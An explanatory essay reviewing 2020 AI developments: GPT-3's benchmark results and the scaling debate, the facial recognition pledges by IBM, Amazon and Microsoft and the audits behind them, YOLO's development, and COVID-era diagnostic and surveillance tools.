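GPT-3 did best on tasks that resembled its training, such as supplying a missing word, or that called for facts that appear often online. It did badly when it had to compare or reason about passages. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, when given 32 examples per task. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has about 1/500 as many parameters as GPT-3, scored 69.0.

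Some arithmetic abilities appeared abruptly as the models grew. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, did so only about half the time. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 80% for three-digit addition and about 10% for five-digit addition. Memorised answers explain little of this performance, because a search for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems found only 17 in the training data.

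Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. They gave the model three articles as examples, then had it write new ones to match the headlines and subheadings of 25 other news stories. About 80 people in the United States judged whether each article they saw came from a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a deliberately poor model, they were right 86% of the time. A program selected the outputs, so the researchers could not pick the best ones. The articles averaged about 200 words, but a smaller test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. The readers judged style and plausibility without checking facts, so an untrue article could pass.

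A model trained on much of the web may already have seen the questions it is tested on. GPT-3's developers tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later searched for overlaps and compared the model's score on each full test with its score on only the questions without overlaps. Most differences were negligible. On one test, which asks what pronouns refer to, they flagged 45% of the questions, and the score on the rest was 2.6% lower. They dropped several tests because nearly all the material was in the training data. This disclosure was unusually frank, but overlapping text is an imperfect sign that a model has seen a question and its answer. The training data may contain the question in different words, or contain a passage used in the question but not the answer.

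### Misuse, bias and energy

The paper listed disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses. Its authors had monitored forums where people discuss such schemes. Since the release of GPT-2, they had seen some talk of misuse but few experiments and no successful operations. They expected that to change once models became reliable enough to save criminals money, and the news test suggested that GPT-3 had made some progress towards that level of reliability.

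To look for bias, the researchers had GPT-3 continue sentences about 388 occupations. For 83% of them, the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. Adding "competent" before the occupation strengthened the lean towards men. The model also used more negative words in passages about Black people than about most other racial groups, and it linked words such as "terrorism" with Islam more often than with other religions. These are crude tests that count which words occur together, and the researchers presented them as a first look. They still show that a company should not let the model sort, say, job applications without much more testing.

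Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations, compared with tens of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with the trained model uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. They did not say how much electricity training used, so readers could not work out how many pages the model would have to generate to exceed it.

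### The OpenAI API and Gwern's fiction

Two weeks after the GPT-3 paper was published, OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns the model's text. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, reported that the API was OpenAI's first commercial product. The headline conflates GPT-3 with GPT-2, the model OpenAI had at first withheld. According to Dynamically Typed, early customers used the API for legal research, customer service and study materials.

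Clark had asked in issue 201 whether language processing was about to repeat what happened in computer vision after AlexNet, when a new method led to a wave of applications. He did not mention GPT-3 there, but three such different businesses using one model was early evidence that this was happening.

Gwern used the API to write fiction, and van der Merwe picked out the Harry Potter parodies in issue 203 of Clark's newsletter. Gwern's prompt asked for a parody in the style of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-3 then produced parodies in other styles without further prompting, including one in the style of Wodehouse in which the headmaster turns his lorgnette "precisely three-quarters of a millimeter to port". Gwern found that the model could attempt almost any text task given only examples or instructions, and called this "eerie".

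A good parody proves that GPT-3 could write one, which no score in the paper would lead anyone to expect. It doesn't show how often the model failed, because Gwern chose which outputs to publish and van der Merwe chose from those. Benchmarks measure a success rate, but only for one kind of prompt, and a poor prompt can hide an ability. For LAMBADA, for example, Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, but with several it beat the previous record by 18 points.

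### The dispute over scaling

Gwern's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argues that neural networks gain new abilities as developers give them more data and compute, without a new idea for each ability. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him too, because he had expected diminishing returns from scaling. In his explanation, a model that predicts text can cut its error a long way by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining mistakes are in places where the next word depends on a fact, a character's motive or a step in an argument, so the model can keep improving only by getting better at those. He also thought that graphs of benchmark scores missed most of what was interesting about GPT-3.

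Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), a reading of a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, contrasted Gwern's view with that of the blogger nostalgebraist. Sceptics saw GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2. They thought GPT-2 had been the real advance, because it showed the power of large Transformers when few people knew of it. They could point to SuperGLUE, where GPT-3 scored a few points higher than BERT-Large despite being enormously larger. The comparison slightly favours BERT-Large, which was trained on the full training sets, while GPT-3 saw 32 examples of each task. But it was reasonable to ask why anyone with a particular task would prefer the larger model.

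The two sides mostly agreed on the scores but disagreed about what would happen next. The smooth fall in loss could not settle this, because nobody knew which abilities a further fall would bring. Gwern could point to the jump in arithmetic, and the sceptics to the chance-level result on word meanings. Brown and colleagues took a position in between. They thought prediction alone would probably reach its limits, and suggested adding images, goals learned from people, and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results.

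Even so, expert opinion was shifting in favour of larger models. NeurIPS named the work of Brown and colleagues an outstanding paper of 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report that Clark co-wrote, records that several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models. One participant compared the effort to a particle accelerator because it needed so many people with different skills.

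Results from later models count against the sceptics on the main point. As of late 2026, the best models prove new mathematical theorems and complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. They are still built on next-word prediction, at a far larger scale than GPT-3. This does not show that scale alone was enough, because their developers also used all three additions that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

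## Facial recognition and pandemic technology in use

Most of the early figures on GPT-3 came from the company that built it, but outsiders had been publishing their own tests of commercial facial analysis software since 2018. In June 2020 three large companies cut back the facial recognition technology they offered the police.

### Three decisions in four days

Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, grouped the companies together, but they made quite different commitments:

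| Company | Date (2020) | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Support for existing clients; anything not "general purpose" |
| Amazon | 10 June | Police use of its facial recognition, for one year | Use by groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft | 11 June | Sales to US police departments until a national law exists | Sales to other customers, including police abroad |

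IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the withdrawal in a letter to five Democrats in Congress, which Bernoff reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Krishna opposed the use of any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He asked for a national dialogue on whether the police should use the technology at all, but not for a ban. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that the company would also stop developing and researching it.

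In its two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon wrote that it had long wanted stronger regulation and hoped a year would give Congress time to pass it. Amazon did not mention race or accuracy, or say whether federal agencies counted as police.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the national law must be "grounded in human rights". No police departments in the United States were customers for the company's software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the promise lost it no existing business. A week later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails in which Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Smith's promise did not clearly cover such a sale.

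### The *Gender Shades* audit

In issue 201, Clark traced the decisions back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested facial analysis software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections were poor measures of how well such software worked on dark-skinned people, because about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another had lighter skin.

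Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker with a six-point scale that dermatologists use, then submitted the pictures to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The percentages of wrong answers were:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
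|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

An overall score hides most of this. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for about 60% of IBM's errors. The study could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data or methods.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the August 2018 versions of the services. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, and found rates of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. These results suggest that public criticism pushed companies to fix their products, and they are some of the best evidence for the third-party audits that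 the April 2020 report on verifiable claims proposed. They aren't proof, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and the other three companies could have tuned their software to this kind of portrait.

The causes of such bias were in dispute again that June. Researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one, and it gave Barack Obama the features of a white man. PULSE searches the possible outputs of a face generator called StyleGAN for a picture that matches the blurred original when shrunk, and many different faces can match. PULSE's creators thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, and Yann LeCun of Facebook blamed data alone. The artist Mario Klingemann replied that StyleGAN could produce diverse faces but PULSE's search failed to find them. He got more varied results with slightly different components,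 which is evidence against LeCun's view, though not a controlled test. Clark sensibly concluded that bias can enter at any stage, including when choosing who builds a system.

### From guessing gender to identifying people

Amazon disputed the audit of its software, arguing that guessing gender and matching a face to an identity are separate tasks, so errors at one are no evidence of errors at the other. The tasks do differ, since a police search compares a suspect's picture with stored photographs, and a wrong gender label need not produce a wrong match.

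In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 police photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of those were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, whereas Amazon advised police to use 99%. A stricter threshold would have removed many of the false matches, but police were not required to use one.

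Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test of matching. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Such gaps matter more in a search of a large database. If an algorithm wrongly matches different people once in a million comparisons, searching a million strangers produces one false match on average, or ten if the error rate is ten times as high.

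NIST found a problem related to the one in *Gender Shades*, but it measured a different task, so Consumer Reports was wrong to write that NIST had confirmed the paper's findings. NIST's results varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed little difference between groups in database searches. Amazon had not submitted its software, so the test could not settle the argument about Rekognition. Better accuracy would answer the complaint about bias, but it would also make the technology more useful for mass surveillance, which was Krishna's other concern.

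### Research and the political moment

Clark thought the companies acted because of both several years of research into bias and the political climate of June 2020. The timing supports him. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years, and Amazon had spent much of that time defending its sales to police, but all three companies changed course within about two weeks of 25 May, when a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. The protests made police technology a public issue, and Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* reported activists' fears that the software could lead to unjust arrests of demonstrators.

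The companies' statements better support the political half of the explanation. Krishna named Floyd and called for tests of bias, but he didn't cite the research. Smith said it was a time for people to listen and learn. Amazon mentioned only Congress and, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, never conceded that its software was biased. The research probably made facial recognition, rather than some other police technology, an obvious target.

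Clark left out money and organised pressure. CNBC reported at the time that facial recognition brought IBM little revenue, which would have made it easy to give up. The companies also faced lawsuits and angry employees over the technology, as well as local bans such as the one campaigners won in 2019 on its use by San Francisco city agencies.

### What became of the pledges

Clark asked in issue 201 which companies would step into the "void" that the three had left. Many police forces already bought from specialists, so the gap was smaller than "void" suggests. On 24 June 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match. The contractor DataWorks Plus supplied the software, which used algorithms from the Japanese company NEC and the American company Rank One. Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs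 from websites, was also selling searches to police. The pledges affected none of these suppliers, but they led the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known user of Rekognition, to stop using it.

Smith had warned that if responsible companies left the market to others, the result might not serve the public. "We need Congress to act," he said. Congress had two relevant bills before it that month. Democrats' police reform bill would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, Michigan Public (2020) reported. The other would have banned federal agencies from acquiring or using biometric surveillance, according to Last Week in AI. Neither bill became law. Padilla (2021), IBM's vice president for government affairs, wrote to Congress in support of the reform bill when it was reintroduced, but none of his four reasons for passing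 it concerned facial recognition.

Each company kept to the letter of its pledge for longer than Congress took to lose interest, but the limits showed:

- **Amazon** extended its pause in May 2021 until further notice. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had listed a project using Rekognition. Amazon said that its pause applied to comparing faces in criminal investigations, and Rekognition can also find objects and text in pictures.
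- **Microsoft** withdrew tools for guessing gender, age and emotion in 2022. In 2024 it barred US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition.
- **IBM** won a contract worth about £55 million from the British Home Office in 2023 to provide a system that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that this was neither general-purpose software nor mass surveillance. The words "general purpose" had turned out to matter a great deal.

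Local and state governments went further than Congress. By the end of 2024, 15 states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition, according to Jake Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. Other places weakened their rules. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022, and by 2025 its police had received live alerts from a private camera network. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after false matches. In most of those cases, officers had skipped basic checks, such as checking an alibi, which better software would not have prevented.

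US federal use of facial recognition has grown. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed in September 2025 to pay Clearview up to $3.75 million, and its officers scan faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. The government named NEC as a supplier for the app in January 2026. In Europe, the AI Act has banned companies from indiscriminately scraping faces to build recognition databases since February 2025. It allows police to identify people in public in real time only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. Britain, by contrast, announced a plan in January 2026 to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

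### YOLO after its creator left

Joseph Redmon stopped developing YOLO because of its military uses and threat to privacy. He had less control over the software than Amazon had over Rekognition. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once" because it examines a picture in a single pass through a neural network, which makes it fast enough for live video.

When Redmon released the third version of YOLO in 2018, he expected advertisers and the military to use it. Two years later, Clark reported on Italian and Mongolian researchers who had connected that version to a consumer drone. Their prototype could follow a chosen object at about 30 frames a second, roughly the speed of ordinary video. Clark guessed that larger versions were less than three years away.

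Alexey Bochkovskiy and two researchers in Taiwan released the fourth version about two months after Redmon said publicly that he had stopped. It ran about 12% faster than the third. When asked for his opinion, Redmon answered, "doesn't matter what I think!", which Clark quoted in issue 196. Critics accused the developer of the fifth version of making misleading comparisons and questioned his right to the name, but none proposed stopping the work. By 2025 the version numbers had passed 12.

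Redmon's departure withdrew only his own labour. Amazon could do more, because it runs Rekognition on its own computers and can cut off a customer. Even then, a police force could turn to another supplier. Clark had earlier given Google as an example of a company changing course, after it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-video project Maven when employees protested. Another supplier, Palantir, took on much of the work, and Maven became one of the military's main AI systems.

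A refusal can still delay a technology or draw attention to a harm, but it stops the technology only when the person refusing has something that others cannot soon copy or buy. Redmon had already given his code away, so we cannot tell from his case what would have happened if he had kept it private from the start.

### Pandemic research: papers, proteins and scans

AI researchers began offering help with COVID-19 before April 2020. In *Import AI 190*, Clark urged readers to work on CORD-19, a collection of 29,000 scientific articles that computers could search and analyse. The White House had requested it, and CSET coordinated its release with partners including the Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft and the National Library of Medicine. By late April it held about 50,000 papers, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How A.I. may make sense of 50,000 coronavirus research papers*.

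Clark's only explanation of why the collection mattered was "Hopefully obvious!" The need was obvious, but it was unclear whether the tools would help. NIST tested part of this question in a contest called TREC-COVID, in which people with medical training judged whether search systems had found relevant papers. It is much harder to establish whether the searches helped doctors or vaccine researchers make better decisions.

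Clark (2020), in *Import AI 189*, reported that DeepMind had used its AlphaFold system to predict the structures of several coronavirus proteins. DeepMind warned that nobody had verified the predictions. Researchers later determined the structure of one of the proteins, ORF3a, by experiment, and DeepMind's prediction proved highly accurate.

Tools for diagnosing patients did much worse. The podcast AI with AI (2020) listed several that appeared around March, including COVID-Net, a neural network for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. On 7 April Laure Wynants and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ*, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. It covered 31 models, for which developers had reported good or excellent results. The reviewers judged every one to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it was.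 Some studies had left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, which distorts estimates of who will die. By its 2021 update, the team had examined 232 models and thought two of them promising.

Michael Roberts and colleagues were even more critical of work on scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021). Of the 2,212 papers they found, 62 met their standards for closer review, and none described a model fit for clinical use. In one common error, the images of patients without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Bad public data made such mistakes easy. *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (2021), by Beatriz Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, found that only nine of more than 100 collections had enough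 documentation to assess properly.

### Cameras, drones and robots for social distancing

Clark's pandemic items from April to June were mostly about watching people. In issue 194 he described a tool from Landing AI, a company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that warned employers when workers stood too close together. Because people far from a camera appear closer together than they are, the tool converted the picture into a view from above. It drew a box around each person, measured the distance between where they stood, and marked people in red if they were closer together than the minimum distance.

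Clark headlined the item "COVID means dystopias can become desirable" and noted that the same tool would suit a tyrant. His only sources were the company's own description and video. Showing that such a system works would require comparing its measurements with real distances, then checking whether workers kept further apart and fewer became infected.

The evidence was equally thin for Skylark Labs, a start-up that flew drones over Punjab in India to spot people who were not keeping their distance. Its founder had published research on recognising people in masks and on detecting violence in crowds from the air. In the crowd study, *Eye in the Sky* (2018), volunteers acted out the violence, and accuracy fell from about 94% with one attacker to 79% with ten. Clark reasonably took the start-up as a sign that uncomfortable research still finds eager customers, but a customer's interest doesn't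 show that the drones could reliably pick out offenders in a real crowd, or that anyone tested whether they could.

Clark's evidence on robots was one remark by the head of Simbe Robotics, who said that robots in shops increased social distancing by replacing people in some tasks. Clark added that robots might be "a cleaner way of cleaning" and told readers to expect more of this. Simbe's robots, however, scan shelves to check stock. Walmart had tried similar robots from another company in about 500 shops, but ended that contract in November 2020 after finding simpler ways to get comparable results. Simbe later won large orders from other chains.

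By late June, AI with AI was discussing a review in *Nature* that found most COVID-19 AI tools were still in development and largely unproven. In his short items that spring, Clark rarely distinguished so clearly between tools that had been announced and tools that had been tested.

### The surveillance forecast for 2025

In *Import AI 218*, dated 12 October 2020, Clark (2020) returned to the subject with a story about a city in Indiana that was considering facial recognition for contact tracing. He predicted that by 2025 it would be clear in hindsight that the pandemic had "led to the rapid development and deployment of surveillance technologies". Clark admitted that the Indiana proposal was only slight evidence. He did not say how to measure the outcome, so the forecast is hard to score.

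Some later events support him. Singapore's government had promised to use its contact-tracing data only against the virus, then disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Garance Burke and colleagues at the Associated Press reported in *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (2022) that Israel's security agency had used its phone-tracking system to send threatening messages to people it suspected of joining unrest in Jerusalem. In China, officials had turned protesters' health codes red to stop them from travelling.

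Other governments withdrew their contact-tracing apps. Norway suspended its app in June 2020 and deleted the data after its data protection authority objected, and Britain closed its app in 2023. Masks also hindered facial recognition for a time. In July 2020, NIST tested existing algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks and found that the best failed to match 5% of people, while many others failed far more often, up to half the time.

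Clark was right that the pandemic would quickly bring new surveillance, and in some countries he was right that it would last. The pandemic explains much less of the growth in facial recognition that Americans and Britons see today, which owes more to immigration enforcement and policing. Clark had described another cause, unrelated to the pandemic, in issue 196, when Baidu won three of the four contests in a competition to analyse traffic video from cities. He argued that states would increasingly compete on their ability to analyse themselves, and that Asian governments working closely with technology companies were ahead.

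In a short story in June, he had also imagined news headlines from 2025, including one about computer vision sales rising in authoritarian countries and falling in democracies. American and British government contracts suggest the opposite for democracies, at least for sales to police and border agencies.
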